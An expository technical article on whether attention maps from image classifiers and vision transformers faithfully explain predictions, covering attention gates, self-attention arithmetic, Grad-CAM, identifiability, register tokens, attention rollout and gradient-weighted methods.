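# Attention maps from image classifiers as explanations, and the effect of built-in rotation and reflection symmetry

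## What an attention map is and what it would mean to trust one

An attention map is a heatmap that shows how much weight a neural network gave each region of an image while processing it. Many image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes, compute these weights in the course of making a prediction. Researchers in medicine, astronomy and other fields present the maps beside the predictions to explain what the network used. For example, when a classifier labels a breast scan "malignant" and the software highlights part of the scan, the radiologist wants to know whether the highlighted region is the reason for the label.

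In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compare seven kinds of heatmap on one breast MRI classifier. They warn that a heatmap can fall on a lesion because of the image's structure or preprocessing, in which case altering the bright region may hardly change the prediction. Whether a heatmap shows what the prediction depends on also varies between networks. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) audited medical vision-language models, which take a scan together with text. The audit checked whether each heatmap overlapped a marked finding better than it overlapped shifted or random boxes, whether it fell inside radiologists' outlines, and whether covering the bright patches changed the output. Every vision-language model failed at least one check, while the chest X-ray classifiers used as controls passed them all. Inspecting the heatmaps more closely would not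 have separated the two groups, so it helps to know where the weights come from.

### The attention gate in a convolutional network

A convolutional network slides small learned filters across an image. At every location *i* of the resulting grid it stores a feature vector $x_i$, a list of numbers recording how strongly each filter responded there. An attention gate is a module that multiplies each of these vectors by a weight. Schlemper, Oktay and colleagues (2018), in *Attention Gated Networks*, designed one for fetal ultrasound and abdominal CT scans, and astronomers later carried it over to radio galaxies. It works in three steps:

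$$q_i = \psi^\top \sigma_1\!\left(W_x^\top x_i + W_g^\top g + b\right) + b_\psi, \qquad \alpha_i = \sigma_2(q_i), \qquad \hat{x}_i = \alpha_i x_i$$

Here $g$ is a gating signal, a feature vector from a deeper and coarser layer that covers a larger part of the image. The matrices $W_x$ and $W_g$ convert $x_i$ and $g$ to vectors of the same length so that the gate can add them, which is why this attention is called "additive". The function $\sigma_1$ sets negative numbers to zero, and the vector $\psi$ combines the results into a single score $q_i$. Then $\sigma_2$ turns the score into the attention weight $\alpha_i$. Training fixes the matrices and the biases $b$ and $b_\psi$, and the gate then computes new weights $\alpha_i$ for each image.

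The last step multiplies the features at each location by that location's weight, $\alpha_i$. If the features are (4, 2), a weight of 0.9 passes on (3.6, 1.8) and a weight of 0.1 passes on (0.4, 0.2). The attention map is a plot of $\alpha_i$ at every location, enlarged to the size of the image.

The choice of $\sigma_2$ affects how to read the colours. A sigmoid maps each score separately to between 0 and 1, so the whole image can be bright at once. A softmax makes the weights sum to one, so making one corner brighter dims the rest. The ultrasound classifier of Schlemper's group passed its final feature map to the classification step ungated, alongside the gated features, so in principle it could have produced a label without using the gates. The network in *Attention-gating for improved radio galaxy classification* (Bowles, Scaife and colleagues, 2020), by contrast, classifies from the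 gate outputs alone.

### Self-attention in a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches instead of sliding filters over it. In the design described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), the network converts each patch into a vector, or token, and adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. An extra token, the class token, corresponds to no patch. It gathers information from the other tokens layer by layer, and the network predicts the label from its final state. A 224 × 224 pixel image with 16 × 16 pixel patches gives a 14 × 14 grid, so there are 196 patch tokens and 197 tokens in all.

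The tokens exchange information through self-attention. From each token the layer computes a query, a key and a value, three vectors that come from three learned matrices. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value flows into the first. With all queries stacked as the rows of *Q*, and likewise for the keys *K* and the values *V*,

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV$$

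where *d* is the length of a query or key vector. The softmax exponentiates every entry of a row and divides by the row's total, so each row of *A* holds positive attention weights that sum to one. Row *i* is the recipe for token *i*: it lists the share of every token's value in the weighted average that the layer computes for it. A layer runs several such operations side by side, each with its own matrices. These are the heads.

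Suppose an image has only four patches, *d* = 4 (so √*d* = 2), and the class token's query is (2, 0, 1, 0).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| A, top left | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.59 |
| B, top right | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.22 |
| C, bottom left | (−1, 0, 0, 1) | −2 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
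| D, bottom right | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The exponentials add up to 12.48, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The class token's new vector is therefore 59% the value of patch A, 22% the value of patch B, and small amounts of the rest. (The layer then adds this result to the vector the token already had.)

These five weights form the class token's row, the top row of *A*, which is the row people usually draw. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) distinguishes it from the leftmost column, which holds the weights from the patches to the class token. People commonly take the row from the last layer, drop the class token's weight on itself and enlarge the rest to the size of the image, as in *Prior Knowledge-Guided Attention in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2022). In a real network with 196 patches, the weights form a 14 × 14 picture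 for each head; *Inter-Instance Similarity Modeling for Contrastive Learning* (2023) prints twelve per image.

A single-head map shows a small part of what the network computed. The base model of Dosovitskiy's group has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which makes 144 attention matrices. With 197 tokens, each matrix has 38,809 entries, and a single-head map shows 196 of them. Anyone who presents "the attention map" of a transformer has therefore chosen one of many possible maps. Dosovitskiy and colleagues instead used attention rollout, which multiplies the matrices of all layers together.

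The best-known of these maps look persuasive. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, a method for training transformers on photographs without labels, and found that the class token's last-layer weights traced the outlines of objects. But a network trained this way has not yet had to choose a class, so an object-shaped map can arise without a decision behind it, and its shape is poor evidence about a decision. Networks trained on labels or captions often have less attractive maps. *Teaching Matters* (2022) found that their middle and final layers showed sparse repeating patterns with no apparent spatial meaning instead of the expected object. Even for DINO, *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) describes the class token's map as noisy.

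### Maps that someone computes afterwards

Attention weights are numbers the network needs for its own calculation. An attribution method, by contrast, is any procedure that scores parts of the input by their importance to an output, and most such procedures run after the network has finished. The most familiar is Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. It starts from the score $y^c$ that the network gave to some class *c* and from the feature maps $A^k$ of a late convolutional layer, one map for each channel *k* (this $A$ has nothing to do with the attention matrix). Then it computes

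$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\right)$$

The derivative measures how much the class score would rise if the feature at position (*i*, *j*) grew slightly. Averaging this derivative over all *Z* positions gives one importance number per channel. The heatmap $L^c$ is the sum of the feature maps, each multiplied by its channel's importance number, with negative values in the sum set to zero. The method does not require altering or retraining the network.

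The user chooses the class *c*, so for a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM gives one map for "cat" and another for "dog". The attention formulas above don't include a class, and a transformer's last-layer map is the same for every label. This difference affects comparisons between the two kinds of map. Poolpol and colleagues removed image patches in order of their brightness on the map and recorded the classifier's confidence. A lower score means that confidence fell faster, and so indicates a better map. Random order scored 0.512, last-layer attention 0.407 and Grad-CAM 0.336. When they averaged Grad-CAM over all the classes to remove the class information, its score worsened to 0.475, behind attention. Part of the advantage of attribution methods therefore seems to come from being given the class. The result comes from one classifier with 57% accuracy on a hard three-way task, which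 is too little to support a general ranking.

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) raise a more basic objection to attention maps. Writing about text models, they argue that an attention weight describes one point in the computation, whereas attribution methods typically follow the whole path from input to output. For a developer who wants to know which inputs mattered to a prediction, they see no reason to prefer attention weights, which the network computes for another purpose. They allow that attention may serve other users with other goals. Some methods combine attention with attribution by multiplying attention weights by gradients of the class score. These also count as attribution methods under the definition above.

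### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what the model used to make its prediction, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on keeping the two separate. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about what the model used, the judge may be worse off than without one.

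Guided Backpropagation is a clear example of a method whose maps can be plausible but unfaithful. This attribution method traces the class score back to the pixels, discarding negative contributions on the way, and produces crisp pictures of the object. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took a network trained on everyday photographs and replaced its learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. The network could no longer recognise anything, but the Guided Backpropagation map of a bird still looked like the bird, so the map can't show how the trained network recognised birds. Adebayo's group noticed that it closely resembles the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained model. Grad-CAM maps did change under the same treatment, as they should.

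Expert approval is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement at all, since people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. Bowles and colleagues report that their maps align well with the regions an astronomer would examine, which is a finding about plausibility. They also hold that the maps can be used to interpret the network's choices, but that claim needs evidence of faithfulness. The fact that attention is part of the network, and not a later addition, does not provide that evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify like any other, with attention as their main example.

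Stability means that similar inputs get similar maps. If two nearly identical images get the same prediction but very different maps, Jacovi and Goldberg count that against the method's faithfulness. Agreement on any number of images proves little, since an edge detector is also stable even though it ignores the classifier. Improving one of the three properties can also worsen another. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, measured them separately on photographs of Mexican buildings, using records of where people had looked as the standard of plausibility. When they added class information to their filtered attention maps, agreement with human gaze rose from 0.773 to 0.807 and the score for removing the maps' bright regions improved from 0.323 to 0.282 (lower is better). However, instability roughly doubled, from 1.76 to 3.59, with a wide spread between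 images.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can measure faithfulness only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and calls this an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since a method may be faithful enough for some models, tasks or inputs but not for all.

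### Images with no right way up

One kind of stability can be defined exactly in mathematical terms. It applies to images whose orientation carries no information about their class. A survey telescope records a galaxy at whatever angle it appears on the sky, and as Bowles and colleagues point out, a radio galaxy turned by 180 degrees is still the same class of galaxy. Technicians lay tissue sections on glass slides at no particular angle. In an aerial photograph taken straight down, "up" may depend only on the aircraft's heading. Orientation matters in other images, such as those of digits, because a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9.

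Reflection symmetry requires a slightly stronger assumption than rotation symmetry. A tissue section can lie on the slide with either face up, and an observer on the far side of a radio galaxy would see roughly its mirror image. Mirroring an aerial photograph, however, puts the traffic on the wrong side of the road.

A classifier *f* is invariant under a transformation *g* if its output stays the same, $f(gx) = f(x)$. A function is equivariant if its output transforms in the matching way, $f(gx) = g f(x)$. Class labels should be invariant and heatmaps equivariant. With the four patches and the weights from the earlier example, a clockwise quarter turn looks like this:

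```
image     map              turned image     turned map
A  B      0.59  0.22       C  A             0.03  0.59
C  D      0.03  0.08       D  B             0.08  0.22
```

Patch A has moved to the top right, and in an equivariant map the 0.59 moves with it. If the new map still had 0.59 at the top left, the weight would now be on patch C.

The rotations by multiples of 360/*n* degrees form the cyclic group $C_n$. Adding reflections gives the dihedral group $D_n$, which has 2*n* members. $C_4$ contains the four quarter turns, counting the turn by zero degrees, and $D_4$ contains these and their four mirrored versions. Quarter turns are practical because they map a square grid of pixels exactly onto itself, while a turn by 45 degrees requires interpolation between pixels. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016) built these symmetries into the layers of a network, and *Rotation Equivariant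 CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) applied the idea to tissue slides, with an invariant output for classifying an image and an equivariant one for outlining regions within it. It is more common to use data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the images, but this encourages the symmetry without guaranteeing it.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, extend the definition to explanations. If *e*(*x*) is the heatmap for image *x*, explanation equivariance means that $e(gx) = g\,e(x)$ for every *g* in the group *G*. They score departures from it by

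$$\mathrm{Equiv}_G(e, x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} s\big[e(gx),\, g\,e(x)\big]$$

where *s* is the cosine similarity between the two maps, so that a score of 1 means they match in pattern for every transformation. An invariant classifier does not bring this property with it. Crabbé and van der Schaar show a network that labels a picture a T-shirt with exactly the same probability before and after a transformation, while the heatmap from Gradient Shap, another attribution method, changes when it should not.

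## What the arithmetic of attention allows a reader to infer

The strongest argument for reading an attention map as an explanation is that the network computes the weights and then uses them. LIME, a popular attribution method, instead hides random parts of an input, records how the output changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. That model is separate from the network and can be wrong about it. Attention weights avoid this error because they are the numbers the network multiplied by. Naim and Asher (2024) add in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* that if attention did nothing useful, a transformer would perform only as well as its other components, and transformers clearly do better.

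All of this supports the view that attention as a whole affects the output. A person reading a heatmap wants to draw a much more specific conclusion, that patch A mattered more to this label than patch B. That conclusion requires assumptions about every step between the attention weight and the class score.

### The weight is one factor in a product

A self-attention head multiplies each weight by a value vector and adds up the results. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the head's output for token *i* as

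$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where $f(x_j)$ is token *j*'s value vector after the head's output matrix $W^O$ has converted it back to full width. What token *j* adds is the product $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, so its size depends on the length of $f(x_j)$ as much as on the weight. A weight of 0.59 on a vector of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 0.30. A weight of 0.22 on a vector of length 4 adds one of length 0.88, although its patch is much the darker of the two on the map.

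Kobayashi's group measured these lengths in BERT, a text transformer with 144 heads, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths averaged 22% of their mean, and in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The extreme case was the separator, a token that marks the end of a passage and carries no content. Earlier researchers had noticed that it receives very large weights and that changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. Its vectors are short, and they tend to be shorter where the weight is larger (a rank correlation of −0.69). A head's weights must sum to one, but the head can still contribute almost nothing by putting them on a token with a short vector. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so differences in length make the weights a noisy guide to the contributions but don't systematically offset them.

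Length still leaves out direction, since a long vector may point somewhere the classifier ignores. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out the whole path for a model small enough to permit it: one attention layer followed directly by a linear layer that produces the score. With a single head, the score is

$$f = \sum_t \alpha_t\, W_\ell v_t$$

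where $v_t$ is the value vector of token *t* and the row vector $W_\ell$ belongs to the final layer. Each token contributes its weight times the number $W_\ell v_t$, which can be large, zero or negative. Suppose the final layer has one such row for "cat" and another for "dog", and take the five weights from the earlier four-patch example together with some invented values:

| Token | Weight | $W_\ell v$ for "cat" | Contribution | $W_\ell v$ for "dog" | Contribution |
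|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, top left | 0.59 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| B, top right | 0.22 | 3 | 0.66 | −2 | −0.44 |
| C, bottom left | 0.03 | −1 | −0.03 | 10 | 0.30 |
| D, bottom right | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.08 |

Patch A is the brightest on the map but adds almost nothing to either score. Patch B raises the "cat" score the most and lowers the "dog" score the most, yet the map gives it the same moderate brightness in both cases. Patch C is nearly black, although it raises the "dog" score the most.

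The table also shows why a raw attention map is the same for every class. The class enters only through $W_\ell$, after the head has computed its attention weights. The problem is clearest when engineers freeze a pretrained transformer and train a new classifier on top. Replacing a classifier of breeds with a classifier of camera models leaves a photograph's attention map unchanged. Training the whole network on labels does affect the attention weights, but it still produces one map per image.

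Lopardo's group then differentiated the score with respect to $e_t$, the vector that represents token *t* at the input. For one head with query *q* and key length *d*, the result is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\left[\,W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\; W_\ell\Big(v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s v_s\Big)\, W_k^\top q\,\right]$$

The first term in the bracket describes how a small change to the token acts through its value. The second describes how the change acts through its key, and therefore its weight, which matters only if the token's value differs from the weighted average of all the values. Because $\alpha_t$ multiplies the whole bracket, gradient-based scores and attention weights tend to rise and fall together in this model. They diverge when the bracket, which an attention map omits, differs between tokens.

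LIME behaves similarly. Its coefficient for a word is approximately proportional to $W_\ell(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha_{h,t} v_{h,t})$, where *h* marks the placeholder that LIME puts in the word's position. If the final layer cancels a word's value, so that $W_\ell v_t = 0$, the first term is zero however large the attention weight is. LIME is fitted afterwards, but its coefficient reflects this cancellation, while the built-in attention weight does not. On one film review, the attention weights ranked "popular" as the most important word, but every gradient and perturbation method that Lopardo and colleagues tried disagreed. They warn that the formulas, which are for a single layer, may not carry over to deeper networks. But more layers add more steps after the weight, which gives little reason to expect the weight alone to do better.

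Attention gates in convolutional networks have a simpler form of the same weakness. A gate outputs $\alpha_i x_i$, so a weight of 0.9 on features close to zero still gives an output close to zero. That output may also raise or lower the class score, depending on the later layers.

### Different weights can give the same output

Suppose that three patches have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) give 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. The weights (0, 1, 0) also give 2. One map lights up the outer patches and the other lights up the middle one, yet the rest of the network receives the same number and makes the same prediction. (A softmax never outputs an exact zero, but the weights (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) give 2 as well.)

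Value vectors in real models have many components, and each component adds an equation that an alternative set of weights must satisfy. One head of the standard base-size vision transformer processes 197 tokens and has value vectors with 64 components. To change the class token's row of weights without changing the head's output, the 197 adjustments must satisfy 64 equations, plus one more to keep the sum of the weights at 1. These 65 constraints leave at least 197 − 65 = 132 independent directions in which the weights can change.

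Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved the general result for text models. They call weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely, and showed that this fails once the number of tokens exceeds the width of the value vectors by more than one. They also showed that the alternative weights can stay positive, as required, because every softmax weight is above zero and a small enough step in any of the free directions keeps it there. The step may have to be very small if a head puts nearly all its weight on one patch, since the other weights then have little room to fall. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the alternative map would look different to a person. The freedom also depends on patch size. Cutting the same 224-pixel image into 32-pixel patches gives only 50 tokens, and 65 constraints will then normally fix the weights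 completely.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, replied that the proof covers only half of the head, because alternative weights may give the same output but the head must also be able to produce them from queries and keys. Those vectors also have 64 components, so the table of query-key matches has a rank of at most 64, meaning that all its rows are combinations of at most 64 independent ones. The group took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and used Brunner's method to construct 1,000 alternative weight matrices for each. All of them would have needed a table of higher rank than the head can produce.

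Bhardwaj and colleagues drew their alternatives at random, and random matrices almost always have the highest rank available, so their experiment provides little evidence about alternatives found by deliberate search. They conclude that the weights are more identifiable than Brunner's proof suggested, but still not guaranteed to be unique. A rough count for an image supports the same conclusion. If the keys and values stay fixed and only the class token's query may change, there are 64 numbers to choose and 64 equations to satisfy. Such a system generally has isolated solutions, possibly more than one, rather than a continuous family.

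Another response is to remove the part of the weights that has no effect. Brunner's group proposed *effective attention*, which splits a row of weights into a part that the value vectors cancel and a part perpendicular to it, and keeps only the second. In the three-patch example, both (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) become (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). The result is unique, but the numbers no longer sum to one, and in other cases some are negative. In BERT, effective attention correlated less with raw attention as passages grew longer, and it lacked the large weights that raw attention places on the separator token in the middle layers.

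Naim and Asher changed the projection so that the weights still sum to one, and call the result *efficient attention*. Both sets of weights in the example then become (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). They also claim to prove that efficient attention never contains negative weights, which would make it a proper distribution. This is false, because with the values 0, 1 and 10 and the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), their projection gives about (0.55, 0.49, −0.04).

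It is unclear what a uniform map explains about a head that put half its weight on each of two patches. The map is unique only because of the projection. The network actually computed the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5), even though other weights would have served equally well. Naim and Asher require a faithful explanation to show that different weights would have changed the prediction, and a reader cannot infer this from the map when the weights are not unique. They allow that this failure is harmless in some tasks, since a film review may contain several passages that would each suffice for the verdict. A photograph of a cat may likewise contain two ears. How far a trained network's attention weights can change is an empirical question, which researchers have studied by searching for adversarial attention distributions.

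### A token does not stay with its patch

Anyone who draws a transformer's last-layer attention weights over an image assumes that the token in row 3, column 5 still represents the patch in that position. This is true at the input, but after one layer the token contains a weighted average of values from the whole image, and after eleven layers it contains averages of averages. Brunner's group used gradients to track this mixing in BERT. They found that a token's own word contributed less with depth but usually remained the largest single contributor, and that most of the rest came from nearby words. If image models behave the same way, the assumption is fairly safe for most patches, but not for all.

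*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) investigated bright specks that appeared on empty background in the attention maps of large vision transformers. The original DINO did not have them. In the largest version of its successor, DINOv2, most output tokens had vector lengths between 0 and 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150. These outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. They occurred on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain sky or wall.

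The group then tested what the outlier tokens contained by training simple linear models on single tokens. These models predicted a patch's position correctly 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token and 22.8% from an outlier. They also reconstructed the patch's pixels less accurately from outliers. However, their accuracy in identifying the type of aircraft in the picture was 17.1% from an ordinary token, 79.1% from an outlier and 87.3% from the class token. Darcet and colleagues infer that the network discards the content of redundant patches and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. A bright speck on the sky therefore shows that the class token drew on the token at that position, but is not evidence that the sky mattered.

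In the most telling experiments, researchers moved the specks. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that fewer than ten neurons in the sixth layer of an OpenCLIP model (a transformer trained on images with captions) consistently caused outliers to form. These neurons belong to an MLP block, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. By copying the neurons' highest activation to chosen patches and setting their activations to zero elsewhere, the group could put the attention peaks anywhere in the image, even in the shape of a heart. When the group moved the peaks to an extra token outside the image, the map became clean and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, stayed at 71.3%. When it switched the neurons off, accuracy fell by about 20%. So the model needs the outliers somewhere, but their position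 in the image is close to arbitrary.

Jiang's group also used the peaks to defend against typographic attacks, in which someone adds a misleading written word to a picture, such as the name of a different object. Shifting the outliers onto the word made the model 43% more robust to such attacks, because an outlier token loses the content of its own patch. The patch's attention weight therefore increased even though what it depicted had less influence.

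Darcet's remedy was to train the network with a few additional tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and which the network can use as storage. One register was enough to remove the visible specks. With four, a method that locates objects from DINOv2's features improved from 35.3% to 55.4% on a standard benchmark, although the same method did slightly worse with OpenCLIP's features. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, confirmed the findings for the largest DINOv2 but also found outliers in some small models. In the second-largest DINOv2, they found patches that had dominant attention weights but tokens of ordinary length, so checking token lengths would have missed them. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that such patches tend to lie at the image's edges and to attract weight across very different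 inputs. Comparing the maps of unrelated images may therefore expose them.

A cleaner attention map is not necessarily more faithful. In *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, Lappe (2025) found that the tidier maps of large models with registers still misrepresent how the network combines local information. Most of what reached the class token in these models came from the registers, which have no location in the image and so do not appear in the map. The heatmap shows only how the class token distributed its weight over the patches.

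### Routes around attention

Even a perfect account of attention would omit part of each layer's computation. A residual connection adds the heads' output to the token's existing vector, so that vector is carried forward whatever the attention weights are. An MLP block, with its own residual connection, then transforms the result. If the class token already holds strong evidence for "cat" when it enters the last layer, that layer's attention map describes only a late addition to that evidence. The MLP block after the last attention step can also amplify or cancel what attention added.

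A model's other components can make up for attention that does not discriminate at all. Lopardo and colleagues cite work on topics in text in which a transformer with uniform attention weights came close to the best possible loss.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, designed attention rollout to address two of these problems, the mixing of tokens and the residual connections. In each layer, it averages the attention matrices of all heads into one matrix *W*. It then mixes in the identity matrix *I*, which stands for each token's own vector passing straight through:

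$$\hat{A} = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Finally, it multiplies the matrices of all layers, with later layers on the left, and takes the class token's row of the product as the map. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains each entry in that row as a sum over all paths from an input token to the class token, where each path contributes the product of the weights along it.

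For example, suppose a network has two layers, a class token and two patches, P and Q. In the last layer, the class token's attention weights are 0.2 on itself, 0.8 on P and 0 on Q, so the raw map shows only P. In the first layer, P's token has weights of 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on Q, while the class token has all its weight on itself. Averaging each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix changes the class token's last-layer row to (0.6, 0.4, 0) and P's first-layer row to (0, 0.6, 0.4), with entries in the order class token, P, Q. Rollout then gives P a score of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and Q a score of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The remaining 0.6 stays with the class token. Q now appears on the map, as it should, because much of what the class token received from P's token had come from Q.

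Attention rollout assumes that information mixes linearly and in exact proportion to the weights. It ignores value vectors, so a token with a short vector counts as much as one with a long vector. It always assigns half the weight to the residual connection, whatever the true proportion in that layer. It also counts all heads equally and leaves out the MLP blocks. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge these simplifications and advise caution. Even so, on a grammar task in text, rollout matched the effect of blanking out each word much better than raw last-layer weights did. They also proposed attention flow, which treats weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow. The computation this requires grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, which for 197 tokens is a factor of about 1.5 billion.

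Rollout does not depend on the class, so it gives an image the same map for "cat" and "dog". Because all its entries are positive, evidence against a class makes the map brighter instead of darker.

Ayyar's group, whose filtered attention maps appeared in the previous section, instead multiplies the matrices separately for each head, keeps only values well above that head's average, and combines the heads at the end, so that averaging does not dilute a head with a strong pattern. But this treats head 3 of one layer as feeding head 3 of the next, when the numbering of heads is arbitrary and every head draws on token vectors to which all the earlier heads have contributed.

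### Weighting attention by gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, made the calculation depend on the class being explained. They start from the score of a chosen class and pass "relevance" backwards through every layer, including the MLP blocks and residual connections, by rules that keep the total constant. At each attention matrix they multiply the relevance by the gradient of the class score, discard negative products, average over the heads and add the identity. They then multiply the resulting matrices across layers, as in rollout. When a residual connection adds a large positive number to a large negative one, the two relevance scores can become very large while their sum stays at one, so the method rescales them.

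Three months later the same three researchers published a simpler version, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), which uses the attention weights themselves in place of the relevance scores. For a class score $y_c$, each layer contributes

$$\bar{A} = \mathrm{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big], \qquad \nabla A = \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A}$$

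where ⊙ multiplies matching entries, the superscript + sets negative numbers to zero, and the mean runs over the heads. The map starts as the identity matrix, *R* = *I*. Working from the first layer to the last, the method replaces *R* by $R + \bar{A}R$, and it finally reads off the class token's row.

The gradient supplies much of what the raw weight lacks. A head's output for token *i* is $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, so by the chain rule

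$$A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_{ij}} = A_{ij}\left(\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial o_i}\cdot v_j\right)$$

The product combines the attention weight, the value vector and the sensitivity of the class score to the head's output. That sensitivity includes the effect of all the later layers. In the one-layer model of Lopardo's group, the product reduces to $\alpha_t W_\ell v_t$, which is the true contribution. It would rank B first for "cat" and C first for "dog" in the cat-and-dog table.

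In a deep network, the method relies on the slope at one point being a good guide to the effect of removing something altogether. This can fail where the score has levelled off, because a patch may be indispensable even though a slight change to it makes no difference. Discarding negative products loses the evidence against the class, and doing so before averaging distorts the result further. If a patch scores +0.3 in one head and −0.3 in another, the two cancel, but the method gives +0.15. Different attention weights that produce the same output can also still give different maps. With the values 1, 2 and 3 and a slope of 1, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) give contributions of 0.5, 0 and 1.5, while the weights (0, 1, 0) give 0, 2 and 0, and both sets total 2.

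Class-discriminative attention maps take a shorter route. Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, score token *i* for class *c* by

$$S_{i,c} = \sum_j T_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial T_{ij}}$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the *j*-th component of the token as it enters the last attention layer and $f_c$ is the class score. No attention weight appears in the formula, but the gradient passes through the last attention layer and so depends on its weights. Negative scores remain, and the published maps show evidence for the class in orange and evidence against it in blue. Brocki and colleagues note that the score would be exact if $f_c$ depended linearly on the tokens, which a softmax and an MLP block prevent. To soften the approximation, they offer one variant that averages over slightly noisy copies of the tokens and another that averages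 along a path from zero to the actual tokens.

The method explains only the classifier and the last layer, as its designers say, so it has to treat each token entering that layer as a stand-in for its patch. In a model with Darcet's outliers, a strong orange square on an empty stretch of sky could describe the token correctly but mislead the reader about the sky.

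## Experiments that replace the attention weights

In 2019, researchers began changing the attention weights in trained networks and recording the effect on the prediction, to find out how far the weights can vary in practice. Much of the later argument about attention as explanation goes back to the dispute that followed, which concerned text classifiers, most of them simpler than a transformer. In these classifiers, an encoder turned each word into a vector, a single attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a label. Developers then displayed the weights as highlighting over the words.

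### Shuffled and adversarial weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

To check for agreement, the researchers scored every word by its gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a slight change in that word, and by leave-one-out, which measures how far the prediction moves when the word is deleted. They then compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is based on how many pairs of words two rankings put in the same order. It is 1 when the rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they agree on half, so a value of 0.4 means they agree on 70% of pairs.

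Most of the classifiers used a recurrent encoder, which reads the text word by word in both directions. The average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets with this encoder, and from 0.48 to 0.84 with an encoder that handled each word separately. For IMDb film reviews, it was 0.37 with the recurrent encoder and about 0.65 with the other.

The encoder matters because it determines what the attention layer weights. A recurrent encoder lets every word influence the vector at every position, so a large weight on the vector at "waste" may reflect information from elsewhere in the sentence. If the encoder processes each word separately, the vector at "waste" describes only that word. A vision transformer's last layer resembles the recurrent case, since the earlier layers have already mixed information between the patches.

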